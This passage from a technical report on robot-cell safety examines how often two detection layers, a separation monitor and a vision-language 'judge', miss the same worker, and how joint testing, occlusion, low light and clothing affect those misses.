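Carried over to encounters, where $p$ is each layer's miss rate, the beta factor gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + \left((1-\beta)\,p\right)^2$$

With $p$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 2%, the chance that both layers miss is about 0.03%, or 3 double misses in 10,000 encounters. The example with hard and easy encounters had 32 double misses, and $\beta$ would have to be about 32% to match it.

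Designers justify the low value with a checklist in the standard's Annex F, which Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* reproduce with the points for each measure. A design needs at least 65 of the 100 points, and a measure that is only partly in place scores no points.

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Separate signal paths and wiring | 15 |
| Diversity: different technologies, designs or physical principles | 20 |
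| Protection against excess voltage, pressure and current | 15 |
| Well-tried components, with attention to ambient conditions | 5 |
| A failure analysis whose results shaped the design | 5 |
| Training in common-cause failures | 5 |
| Immunity to electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Immunity to temperature, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |

Without the diversity points, 80 points remain, so two identical cameras running identical detectors can pass. They would still reach exactly 65 if they also lost the points for separate wiring. Two layers may even earn the diversity points without detecting people in different ways, because the examples for that measure include components from different manufacturers.

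These weights are engineering judgments, and other checklists set them differently. O'Reilly's *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* has two scoring columns. In one, pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one earns up to 100 points, compared with 15 for separating all signal cables. In the other, the same pairing earns up to 25, compared with 52 for separating the cables.

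The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 seems to have kept the points. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a review of the changes by Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports no changes to the scoring. It reports longer descriptions of the measures and a requirement to document an engineering assessment of common causes. That assessment has to cover expected use and foreseeable misuse, so a careful assessor could ask what happens when a worker crouches. The edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

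The larger difficulty is that the beta factor was designed for components that break. If a power surge destroys two input circuits, or heat ages two relays, the channels stay broken until someone repairs them. The usual calculations assume a constant hourly rate of such failures and give credit for self-tests that detect them. When both layers miss the crouching worker, every component is intact and every self-test passes. The miss ends without any repair when the worker stands up. How often it happens depends on how often people crouch there, not on the age of the electronics. More shielding and separate cables would earn points but would not help either layer detect the worker.

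Safety engineers call failures that result from the design systematic, as opposed to random. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition has a separate clause on systematic failures that requires a plan for managing specification, implementation and changes. Good management can prevent many mistakes, but it does not show how often the finished system misses a person.

A network gives the same answer to the same image every time, but its failures in use still occur with some probability because nobody can predict which images it will receive. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) makes this argument for software in general. The probability that both safety layers miss the same person has to be measured.

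### What a joint test has to record

Testing the monitor one week and the judge the next gives a miss rate for each, but not how often both miss the same person. Measuring that requires running both layers on the same encounters and recording each layer's output. If the bench example were real, a log of 10,000 encounters would look roughly like this.

| | Judge detects the person | Judge misses | Total |
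|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects the person | 9,832 | 68 | 9,900 |
| Monitor misses | 68 | **32** | 100 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

The judge's miss rate among the cases the monitor missed should be reported next to its overall miss rate. Here, the judge missed 32 of the monitor's 100 misses, compared with 1% of cases overall. Knight and Leveson use the same comparison to define independence, which requires that knowing one version has failed does not change the probability that the other fails. Because the 32% is based on only 100 monitor misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 42%.

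The 32 cannot come from the layers' own logs, because a double miss looks the same there as an empty bench. Knight and Leveson found this flaw in earlier studies of software versions, which counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed and so could miss errors the versions shared. A joint test needs a separate, more reliable record of where people are.

It also needs a deadline, so a judge that detects the worker three seconds after the arm has started should count as having missed. The judge has to keep running after the monitor has stopped the robot, with its verdict logged but not acted on. Otherwise the log will lack the encounters that show what the judge would have added.

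### How NIST tested human detection

*Performance Evaluation Methods for Human Detection and Tracking Systems for Robotic Applications* (Shneier, Hong and colleagues, 2015) describes test methods of this kind developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A journal paper, *Performance Evaluation of Human Detection Systems for Robot Safety*, followed in 2016. The NIST team measured people's positions in the room, whereas earlier evaluations had mostly compared a detector's output with outlines drawn by hand on the images. Participants wore hard hats carrying reflectors for a motion-capture system and receivers for a laser positioning system, which the manufacturer rates as accurate to 0.25 mm.

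The team ran each of 34 experiments five times with different people, using 15 participants in all. The participants stood, walked or jogged in a 5 by 5 m area, alone or in groups of up to five, with and without cardboard boxes in the way. In some runs, a motorized sled pulled a roughly human-sized box through the scene to test whether the detector would misclassify it as a person.

The main safety measure is the "false clear area", the floor space that the detector wrongly classifies as free of people. The evaluation software starts with a black map of the floor and paints a white circle around each person's true position. It then paints a black circle around each position where the detector reported someone. Any remaining white is space where a robot might move and hit a person, and a safe system should leave none in any frame of any test. Painting white circles around the detected positions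 first, then black circles around the true ones, gives the "false occupied area", where the robot would stop or take a detour when no one is there.

The method treats floor hidden behind an obstacle as occupied, since a person might be standing there. It also extends the map over the robot's reaction time, so the clear area must be free of people now and remain so until the robot can respond.

Shneier and colleagues tried out the measures on a detector whose developers had reported finding 99% of people in a standard image collection. In tests at NIST with an RGB-D camera, it found a single moving person 59% of the time in an open scene and 11% of the time among obstacles. In one test it missed a person who walked directly in front of the sensor, perhaps because of other people in the background. The team counts false clear areas in 97 of 169 tests, although their results by category add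 up to only 71. Either count is far from zero, even with lenient settings that drew a circle of only 10 cm around each person and allowed for no reaction time. The detector is more than a decade old, so these results don't show how well current ones work, but the drop from 99% shows that a high score on one image collection may mean little in a workplace.

All 50 tests with stationary people passed, but many passed because nobody was ever inside the relevant area. Those tests were not encounters, so counting all 50 as evidence of successful detection would be misleading.

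The NIST tests scored one detector at a time, but the same map could easily score two layers together. The software would paint people's true positions white, then black out every place where either layer reported a person. Any white left would show where both layers had missed someone. A judge that returns only ALLOW or REFUSE gives no positions, so a tester would have to black out the whole map whenever it refused, and check that it refused because of the person and not something else, such as a knife.

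### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a joint test finds no double miss in $n$ independent encounters. The true rate $p$ need not be zero. The largest value that still fits the result at 95% confidence is the one for which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a double miss, or 150 shifts at the bench. If one double miss occurs, the test needs about 47,000 encounters. A system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would still have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a double miss.

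Discovering that two layers are not independent takes far less testing. At the example's rate of 0.32%, a test of 1,000 encounters would have a 96% chance of producing at least one double miss. A short joint test is therefore worth running even when the long one isn't feasible.

The trials must also be independent of each other. A worker who crouches for ten seconds in front of a camera taking 30 images a second produces 300 images but only one independent trial. Repeating the test a hundred times with the same person, posture and lighting adds little information, because if the layers miss the person the first time, they will probably miss them every time.

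Testers can save effort by staging hard conditions instead of waiting for them. Only 2% of encounters at the bench are hard, so a random sample would need about 50,000 encounters to include 1,000 hard ones. If testers stage 1,000 hard encounters and both layers miss the person in 160 of them, the double-miss rate for hard encounters is 16%, give or take about 2 percentage points. Multiplying 16% by 2% gives 0.32% for the bench as a whole.

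Without the weighting, a test made up of crouching workers would greatly overstate the miss rate of a normal shift. Littlewood and colleagues stress that tests predict reliability in use only if the cases are statistically representative of that use. Finding out how common hard encounters are requires observing the actual workplace. If they make up 4% of encounters, the double-miss rate doubles to 0.64%. Easy encounters also need testing, because even 1,000 without a double miss are consistent with a double-miss rate of up to 0.3% among them.

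Within each condition, testers should again compare the judge's miss rate on encounters the monitor missed with its miss rate on all encounters. In the example, both rates are 40% for hard encounters, so the difficulty of the condition explains all of the overlap. If the judge missed 90% of the hard encounters that the monitor missed, something more specific would be causing both layers to miss, such as a particular housing in a particular place, and testers could look for it.

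Practical testing cannot confirm failure rates nearly as low as those that safety standards require of components. Performance level d, a common requirement for robot safety functions, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. At 25 encounters an hour, meeting that limit would require both layers to miss the same person in fewer than 1 in 25 million encounters. Demonstrating this would take about 75 million encounters without a double miss. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish failure rates in this range. They add that using multiple versions of the software does not solve the problem, because experiments cannot confirm at such low rates that the versions fail independently.

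## People hidden from the camera

When a gearbox housing stands between the camera and a worker, no light from the worker reaches the lens, and no software that reads the image can make up for that. The robot's own arm, a rack of part bins or a second worker can block the view in the same way. Each leaves a blind region behind it that widens with distance. An object of width $w$ at distance $d$ from the camera hides a strip whose width at a greater distance $D$ is

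$$w \times \frac{D}{d}$$

### A worker behind the part rack

Suppose a rack 0.6 m wide stands 1.0 m from the bench's camera and is as high as the camera, so nobody is visible above it. The table gives the width of the blind region and how long a worker who takes up 0.5 m stays completely hidden while walking straight across it at 1.6 m/s.

| Distance from camera | Width of blind region | Time fully hidden |
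|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.2 m | 0.4 s |
| 3 m | 1.8 m | 0.8 s |
| 4 m | 2.4 m | 1.2 s |

Walking toward the rack along the middle of the blind region is more dangerous than walking across it, because the worker stays hidden all the way. Suppose that, measured along the line from the camera through the rack, the worker starts at 4.5 m and the gripper is at 2.0 m, 1.2 m to one side. The edge of the blind region passes about 0.6 m from the gripper. The worker walks 2.5 m, turns toward the arm and comes into view after about 1.8 s. By then the worker has been inside the protective separation distance of 1.84 m for more than a second, and the first gap the monitor can measure is 0.6 m, which is too short for the arm to stop in time.

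A worker who stops behind the rack to look for a bearing can stay hidden for minutes. This matters most for monitors that allow robots to work very close to people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that let a robot keep moving about 0.2 m from a person, on the assumption that the system measures the person's pose continuously.

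The region an arm hides from the camera moves with the arm. An upright forearm 0.15 m thick and 0.5 m from the lens hides a strip 0.6 m wide at 2 m, enough to cover a person. The strip moves four times as fast as the forearm, so a forearm drifting sideways at 0.4 m/s would keep hiding someone walking behind it at 1.6 m/s. This is unlikely on any one occasion, but it becomes more likely over a day because the arm keeps repeating its motions.

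The camera's height also affects how much of a person is hidden. With the camera 2.4 m above the floor, a colleague 1.8 m tall who stands 1.5 m away hides everything below 1.4 m at a distance of 2.5 m. A standing worker's head and perhaps shoulders remain visible there, but a crouching worker is hidden. Raising the camera to 3.0 m lowers the hidden height to 1.0 m, so mounting it higher is a cheap improvement where the ceiling allows.

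### When part of the body shows

With partial occlusion, the result depends on what the software does with the part that remains.

A box detector's confidence tends to fall as less of a person's body is visible, and the detector misses the person once confidence drops below its threshold. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), which presents an improved detector for crowded scenes, shows that its baseline responded weakly or not at all to some people behind obstacles and tended to merge overlapping people into one blob. A monitor that receives one box for two workers may measure the distance to only one of them.

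A keypoint estimator can detect a person but miss a limb. *Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction* (Švarný, Straka and Hoffmann, 2018) adds an allowance to each keypoint for the flesh around it, 0.15 m for a wrist or an elbow. If a bin hides the wrist and the software drops its keypoint, the elbow's allowance does not reach the hand, which may be 0.4 m away. If the network instead estimates where the wrist is, the camera measures the depth of the bin at that pixel. *Benchmarking 3D Human Pose Estimation Models under Occlusions* (2025) reports that wrists, feet, nose and head have the largest position errors when hidden. The wrist is one of the body parts nearest the gripper during a handover.

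The same thing happens to distance measured over a whole box. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from KITTI, a collection of images recorded on German roads. A half-hidden pedestrian was 20.8 m away, judging by apparent height, but the nearest surface inside the box, which belonged to whatever stood in front, was 13.6 m away. An error toward the camera is unsafe if the robot is on the far side of the person. If a bin is 1.0 m from the camera, a worker at 2.5 m and the arm at 3.0 m, all in a line, software that places the worker at the bin computes a gap of 2.0 m between worker and arm instead of 0.5 m and permits full speed.

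A VLM might infer a whole worker from one boot because it knows a lot about scenes. The evidence from 2025 is discouraging, though newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) tested 22 models on questions about 1,365 composed images with hidden objects. They did much worse than people, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning closed the gap. *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tested four VLMs on counting objects arranged in a pattern, and all counted worse when something covered part of the pattern. Telling the models where the hidden objects were improved their counts, but a judge at the bench would not have that information. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that VLMs often describe an essential part of an object as visible after someone has removed it from the picture, which makes their descriptions unreliable evidence of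 what the camera recorded.

### Miss rates by degree of occlusion

Most measurements come from street scenes. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested YOLOv8x, a widely used box detector, on KITTI. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) compiles older results, including those of the 2020 detector BGCNet, on CityPersons, a set of city street images.

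| Dataset and detector | Visible | Partly hidden | Largely hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8x (2026) | 3% missed | 10% missed | 27% missed |
| CityPersons, BGCNet (2020) | 6.1% | 8.0% | 43.9% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The CityPersons figures average the miss rate over several false-alarm settings, and "largely hidden" there means less than 65% of the person's box is visible. The best detector in that compilation, from 2022, still had a miss rate of 32.6% on this group.

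Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on almost 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities, in a dataset that marks each joint as visible or hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when the same joint was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for arm and shoulder joints and 4.7 for points on the head. The paper describes pedestrians behind low, wide obstacles such as cars as a typical case. A workbench likewise hides the legs of anyone standing behind it.

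The miss rate depended heavily on the detector and threshold. Cascade R-CNN, trained on pedestrians, missed 5.6% of people, and hidden leg joints added only about 6 points. The general-purpose YOLOv12-X missed 18.9%, and hidden knees or ankles added about 33 points. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased YOLOv12-X's miss rate to 51.3%. If an integrator raised the threshold to stop nuisance alarms, the detector would probably miss many half-hidden people first.

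Detection should be easier at a bench because workers are closer to the camera than most pedestrians, but the different angle of an overhead camera may not help. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that a detector trained on KITTI lost about half its accuracy on street scenes from Lagos, so the 27% should not be applied to a factory. The ninefold rise from visible to largely hidden people may transfer better, but that is a guess until someone measures it in robot cells. Fully hidden people are mostly missing from such results because annotators mostly label people they can see.

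*A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports similar evidence from a workshop experiment, although the experiment tested recognition of a worker's intentions, not detection. Covering the face reduced the model's accuracy by 11%. Accuracy was 43% with the upper body hidden and 30% with the whole body hidden.

Better training helps only somewhat. When Onyenweaku and colleagues masked parts of the training images to simulate occlusion, YOLOv8x's accuracy score rose by 0.041 on the hard KITTI cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not improve on CityPersons. Giving the detector an estimated depth map as well made the detector perform worse.

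### NIST's map of the unseen floor

A monitor can also keep track of the areas hidden from its sensors. NIST worked on this while the separation rules were still in draft. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a testbed in which a robot arm hung from a rail between two columns, with a laser scanner at the base of each column. The scanners faced each other about 5 m apart, roughly 0.4 m above the floor and below the arm's travel. Software grouped their readings into legs and the legs into people, and stopped the arm when anyone came too close. The limit was 2.15 m when the arm was moving at 0.5 m/s.

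The team realized that one person standing in front of a scanner could mask the approach of another, so they extended the tracker to compute the hidden areas:

1. Joining up each scanner's readings gives an outline of the floor it can survey.
2. The software lays the two outlines over each other, and the lines where they cross divide the floor into polygons.
3. It picks a point inside each polygon and compares the point's distance from each scanner with the range that scanner measured in the same direction.
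4. If the point lies beyond the measured range for both scanners, the polygon is hidden.

The display showed areas hidden by fixed objects in yellow and areas hidden by moving objects in red. Szabo and colleagues had not yet designed a way to pass this map to the stop controller, so the arm would keep moving beside a red area as if it were empty. They therefore could not use the testbed to measure how much working time the robot would lose by stopping for hidden areas. In a companion paper from the same month, *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) consider the crudest rule, shutting the robot down as soon as anything partly blocks a single sensor, and judge that it would "greatly diminish" collaboration.

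The tracker could also miss people because it recorded fixed objects at start-up and ignored the places where they stood. If someone later moved a cart out of the cell, the tracker would keep ignoring that spot, and a person could enter through it undetected until an operator recorded the background again.

### Stopping for space that may be empty

*Intelligent Monitoring of Assembly Operations* (Anderson-Sprecher, 2011), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, had already connected unseen space to the stop command. Anderson-Sprecher put a 3D camera at each corner of a 4 by 4 m cell and divided the space into 5 cm cubes. Every cube starts with a 50% probability of being occupied. A camera ray lowers the probability for the cubes it passes through, raises it at the surface it hits, and leaves it unchanged behind that surface. Because the system treats any cube at 50% as possibly occupied, it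 responds to space that no camera can see as if a person were there.

This closes the gap in the stopping rule but causes false stops. Cameras can never see inside a solid workbench, so Anderson-Sprecher needed an extra algorithm to work out which enclosed spaces nobody could enter. The moving arm also kept changing what the cameras could see, and false zones appeared around the robot's base even though the cell held almost nothing else. Anderson-Sprecher calls such unnecessary stops a major challenge for real workplaces. The test conditions were also undemanding. The arm moved at 16 cm/s, and the margins around people were 15 cm, though a person moving at 2 m/s would need about 60 cm. A robot in a cluttered cell with full margins would presumably stop more often.

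Slowing the arm delays the work less than stopping it. At the bench, the monitor could assume that a person is about to step out from the edge of the rack's blind region, 0.6 m from the gripper. If the designers leave out the intrusion margin, as Bricher and Müller did, the arm may still move at about 0.5 m/s, half its normal speed. If they include the 0.85 m margin, no speed is low enough, and the arm has to stand still whenever it is beside the rack.

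For mobile robots, *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments* (2025) draws two tangent lines from the robot past each obstacle to mark the blind region. It places risk zones along these lines because a person at the edge poses the greatest danger. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) requires the robot always to have a backup maneuver that avoids everywhere a hidden obstacle could reach in the meantime. This guarantees safety only if hidden obstacles move within the predicted limits, so it does not cover a person who runs faster than assumed.

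### More views and longer memory

A second camera facing the first from the other end of the bench removes most of the blind region behind the rack, because it can see a worker whom the rack hides from the first camera. Both cameras can still miss a worker who has something on both sides, such as one standing between the rack and a colleague. A VLM judge would also have to work out how the two images fit together.

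Combining the views can itself erase a person. Anderson-Sprecher's system adds up each camera's evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "occupied" divided by that of "empty". If one camera gives a cube an 80% chance of being occupied and the other gives it 10%, the sum is

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.39 - 2.20 = -0.81$$

which is a probability of about 31%, and the cube counts as empty. This can happen when the cameras take their pictures at slightly different moments, so that a moving forearm is in the cube for one and not yet there for the other. Anderson-Sprecher warns that arms and other thin objects may vanish in this way, and that poor calibration can have the same effect. A rule that stops the robot on either camera's evidence avoids the problem but adds false alarms.

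Sensors mounted on the arm move with it. Kumar, Arora and Sahin (2019), in *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays*, fastened three rings of eight small laser rangefinders around the links of an industrial arm. An obstacle that blocks a sensor's view of a person often blocks the arm's path as well, which makes the occlusion less dangerous. Each sensor covers 25 degrees, so eight of them, evenly spaced, leave gaps of 20 degrees between neighbors. At a distance of 1 m, each gap is about 0.35 m wide, enough to miss a person's outstretched arm. The sensors' range is at most 1.5 m, less than the 1.84 m the bench requires, so a robot arm that relied on them alone could run at little more than half speed.

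The sensors also detect the robot's own links. The software predicts the distance at which each sensor should detect a link and discards readings close to that distance, so it could also discard a hand there. Arora (2019), in *Perception Methods For Speed And Separation Monitoring Using Time-of-Flight Sensor Arrays*, used the rings to track a person's position on the floor and concluded that the rings give reliable information only intermittently.

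A tracker that has followed a worker to the edge of the rack can cover a short gap in visibility by treating the worker as still behind it. NIST's tracker predicted each person's next position by assuming constant velocity, which works for half a second of walking but fails for a worker who stops to crouch. The cautious alternative is to expand the set of possible positions at walking speed. After 1.8 s out of sight, the worker could be anywhere in the blind region within 2.9 m of where they were last seen, and the monitor must again treat the whole region as occupied. Tracking also cannot account for someone who was already behind the rack when the system started.

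A monitor could treat partial occlusion as a warning and widen its margin. To estimate occlusion, Onyenweaku and colleagues multiply the nearest depth inside a person's bounding box by the height of the box. A low product suggests that something closer is in front of the person. On KITTI, this score ranked a largely hidden pedestrian as more likely hidden than a fully visible one about 91% of the time, without any training on occlusion. It cannot flag the 27% that the detector misses, since they have no box. On their own recording from a low robot-mounted camera, the score did no better than flagging the smallest boxes.

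### Where the sensors stand

Replacing the camera with a laser scanner does not help by itself, because the rack blocks a laser too. If the scanner sits at the foot of the camera's post and the rack reaches the floor, both sensors have nearly the same blind region, and neither can detect the worker who walks up behind the rack.

If the same two sensors are mounted elsewhere, each can detect people the other misses. A scanner 0.4 m above the floor can scan beneath an open-legged bench and detect a crouching worker whom a housing on the benchtop hides from the camera. A crate on the floor may block the scanner but not the camera, which has a view over it. The cheapest fix is often to move the furniture. If the rack is pushed flat against a wall, nobody can stand behind it.

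## Darkness, glare and clothing

A worker can stand in full view of the camera and still not show up in the image. Each pixel counts the electrons that light releases during the exposure. Software can find the worker only if the counts for the worker differ enough from those for the surrounding floor and bench.

### How a picture loses a person

Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. The camera's electronics add readout noise of $\sigma$ electrons. The ratio of signal to noise in one pixel is

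$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N + \sigma^2}}$$

With readout noise of 5 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 31 for a signal of 1,000 electrons, 9 for 100 and 1.7 for 10. Raising the camera's gain brightens the picture but also amplifies the noise.

Noise does the most harm when clothing resembles the background. Suppose a worker's dark overalls reflect 20% more light than the rubber mat beneath them. In good light, a pixel on the overalls collects 1,200 electrons and a pixel on the mat 1,000, a difference of almost six times the noise. With a twentieth of the light, the counts fall to 60 and 50, and the difference is about as large as the noise. A detector can average over many pixels, so it may still recognize the broad shape of a back in light too dim for it to detect a hand.

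A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. During a 1/30 s exposure, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s moves about 5 cm, and a hand reaching at 2 m/s moves almost 7 cm, which is most of the hand's width.

Too much light can also hide a worker. Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, put the dynamic range of a conventional camera at about 60 dB, so the brightest detail it can record is about 1,000 times as bright as the darkest. A pale floor in direct sun and black overalls in the shade beside it can differ by more than that. If the camera adjusts for the floor, the overalls turn solid black, and if it adjusts for the overalls, the floor and anyone standing in the sun turn white.

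Exposure adjustment also takes time. In Feng and Zhou's simulation of a vehicle leaving a tunnel, sunlight saturated 35% of the pixels, and the exposure took about 0.4 s to recover. A loading door that opens next to the bench could blind both layers for a similar time, during which a worker and an arm approaching each other at 2.6 m/s would close about 1 m.

### Person detectors in low light

*Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) measured how much light one detector needs. The researchers started with 500 brightly lit people in raw camera images and darkened them in steps, adding the noise a real sensor would produce at each light level. The detector's average precision, a score that counts both missed people and false alarms, fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and the detector found nobody below 3.5 electrons.

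In the original photographs, fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people averaged under 100 electrons per pixel, and accuracy looked roughly constant across all light levels. A supplier who tests a detector on ordinary factory images could wrongly conclude that light level does not affect its accuracy.

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors of different design on two collections of aerial search-and-rescue images. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clear images and then kept it fixed, as the operator of a real system would. Reducing the light by 4.5 stops (each stop halves the light) left all three detectors with zero detections on both collections. That is a dim dusk exposure, not darkness. For a camera that did not adjust, it would be equivalent to dimming a bench from 500 lux to about 22 lux. In 300 real drone images taken at night, 2 of 759 people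 were detected.

People are tiny in aerial images, so a detector above a bench should keep working in dimmer light. But all three designs failed together at this light level, with the second detector missing 100% of the people the first had missed, however different its network. Training on milder darkness restored detection of only 6 to 19 of every 100 people at the darkest level, and it did not improve detection in real night images.

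Feng and Zhou's color-camera detector kept working in dimmer light. They trained it on about 60,000 road images taken from dawn to night, and it found 38% of people in low light, compared with 47% in good light. The dark and bright images came from different places, so the researchers also darkened bright scenes artificially. The detector kept 87% of its accuracy score when scenes were 3 stops darker, 36% at 6 stops and 18% at 7. Their simulated camera raised its gain as the light fell, which may explain much of the difference from *AegisBench*. In low light, the detector found 43% of nearly stationary medium-sized objects but only 19% of the fastest.

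Their setup also had an event camera that shared the color camera's optics. An event camera's pixels report changes in brightness instead of brightness, which lets it work across a much wider range of light. A detector running on its output found 69% of people in low light. Feng and Zhou also counted the people whom only one sensor found, 2,478 for the event camera and 143 for the color camera, out of roughly 7,400. From these counts, the event detector found about 54% of the people the color detector missed, compared with 69% of people overall, so the two detectors' misses were not independent.

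The event camera might work less well fixed above a bench. Feng and Zhou mounted theirs in a moving car, so even stationary objects produced changes in brightness. A fixed camera would get very little signal from a worker who crouched and kept still.

### Vision-language models on degraded images

In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested VLMs on roughly 9,400 questions about rooms in homes, such as whether a cushion is visible or which object is closest. They darkened the images by 2 to 9 stops and added realistic sensor noise. All the models lost accuracy. At the two darkest levels, some scored 30–35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and some did worse than a language model that received no image.

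At 9 stops, one 8-billion-parameter model answered that an object was absent 89% of the time when it was present and about 95% of the time when it was absent. Its "no" therefore carried hardly any information. A judge that behaved this way with people would answer ALLOW in the dark almost regardless of whether anyone was at the bench.

Stronger models handle darkness better. In a separate test with open questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 75% to 67% after a loss of 7.5 stops of light, while people's scores fell from 85% to 51%. GPT-4o may extract more from a dark image than a human viewer, or it may be good at guessing what homes usually contain. Guessing would not help it detect a worker crouching where workers rarely are. GPT-4o is an old model and current ones may do better, but no model can recover light that the sensor didn't collect.

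Software that brightens the image before the VLM processes it improved accuracy at the two darkest levels but reduced it at the three milder ones. An integrator who left it on permanently could make the VLM's judgments less accurate on most evenings.

Robots often run smaller or compressed models because large ones need more computing power than the robot carries. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested two such models, one with 7 billion parameters stored at reduced precision and one with 500 million. After blurring 100 photographs that both models had answered questions about correctly, Erol found that each model got 3 wrong. The larger model's accuracy did not fall when it ran at higher precision, while that of a related 3-billion-parameter model fell by 4 points. With only 100 images, differences of this size could be chance. The blur was also mild, so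 the experiment is weak evidence that a compressed model could recognize a blurred person in a dim work cell.

### What depth cameras add

Depth cameras differ in how much they depend on the light in the room. A passive stereo camera finds the same point in two ordinary images and uses the shift between them to compute the point's distance. A structured-light camera projects a known infrared pattern and measures how surfaces distort it. The Intel RealSense D-series, used in several of the research monitors, combines these methods, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). It computes depth from the views of two infrared cameras, and an optional projector adds texture to plain surfaces. A time-of-flight camera emits infrared light and computes distance from how long the light takes to return.

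| Type | Darkness | Direct sunlight | Dark fabric | Shiny or reflective material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stereo | Loses points to match | Works until the images saturate | Few points to match if the cloth is plain | Highlights appear in different places in the two images |
| Structured light | Works | The sun can drown out the pattern | Little of the pattern comes back | The pattern reflects away or saturates the sensor |
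| Infrared stereo with projector | Works | Can use natural texture instead of the pattern | Little of the pattern comes back | The pattern reflects away or saturates the sensor |
| Time of flight | Works | Usually works, with some invalid pixels | Weak return, so depth may be invalid | Saturation or stray reflections |

Experiments mostly agree with this. *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025) cites tests in which a passive stereo camera did worse in low light and infrared projection helped in the dark. In *Analysis of Depth Cameras for Proximal Sensing of Grapes*, the first-generation Kinect, a structured-light camera, produced no outdoor measurements until after sunset, while the newer cameras worked in direct sun. But a camera that works in sunlight can still fail to capture part of a person. *What Can We Learn from Depth Camera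 Sensor Noise?* shows a face where strong sun burned out the pixels on one side.

Clothing affects how much infrared light returns to a time-of-flight camera. The return is roughly proportional to the fabric's reflectivity divided by the square of the distance, so overalls that reflect 5% of the infrared return as much at 2 m as a jacket that reflects 20% returns at 4 m. Visible color is a poor guide to infrared reflectivity because some black dyes reflect infrared well. According to *Towards comparable quality-assured Azure Kinect body tracking results in a study setting*, a return that is too weak or too strong can make the measurement invalid. Orbbec, which makes and sells these cameras, warns in its guide *Depth Camera Requirements for Collaborative Robot (Cobot) Safety Systems* that dark, low-texture or loosely draped material, which is common in workwear, can make detection less reliable.

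Some cameras fill in missing pixels from the surrounding values. *Event Spectroscopy* (2025) found that this made a RealSense camera overestimate depth. For a camera above the bench, overestimating depth makes a surface appear lower than it is, so the filled pixels could place a crouching worker's back at floor level and make the worker indistinguishable from the floor in the depth image.

Whether depth helps in the dark also depends on the order of processing. A time-of-flight camera can measure the crouching worker's back with the lights off. But Svarny and colleagues' system reads depth only at body parts it has found in the color image, so if that image is black, it never uses the depth data. A monitor that compared the depth image with a stored one of the empty bench would still stop the arm. Depth doesn't help the judge if it receives only a color image.

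Designers can at least test sensors with representative clothing. The International Electrotechnical Commission's specification TS 62998-3 (IEC, 2023) gives guidance on choosing test objects whose materials represent the people a sensor has to protect. Safety laser scanners also depend on reflected light, but their makers specify the darkest surface the scanners must detect.

### Reflective clothing in tests of automatic braking

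Car tests show that clothing meant to protect people can hide them from a detector. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports tests of automatic braking in three 2023 models. Each car drove at 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing its path in the dark. The dummy wore black clothes, a reflective jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. The pattern of the strips was similar to that on road workers' outfits. The table gives the average speed reduction for two of the cars on low beams.

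| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | **0%** | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | **0%** | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | **0%** | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | **0%** | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | **0%** | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | **0%** | 32% |

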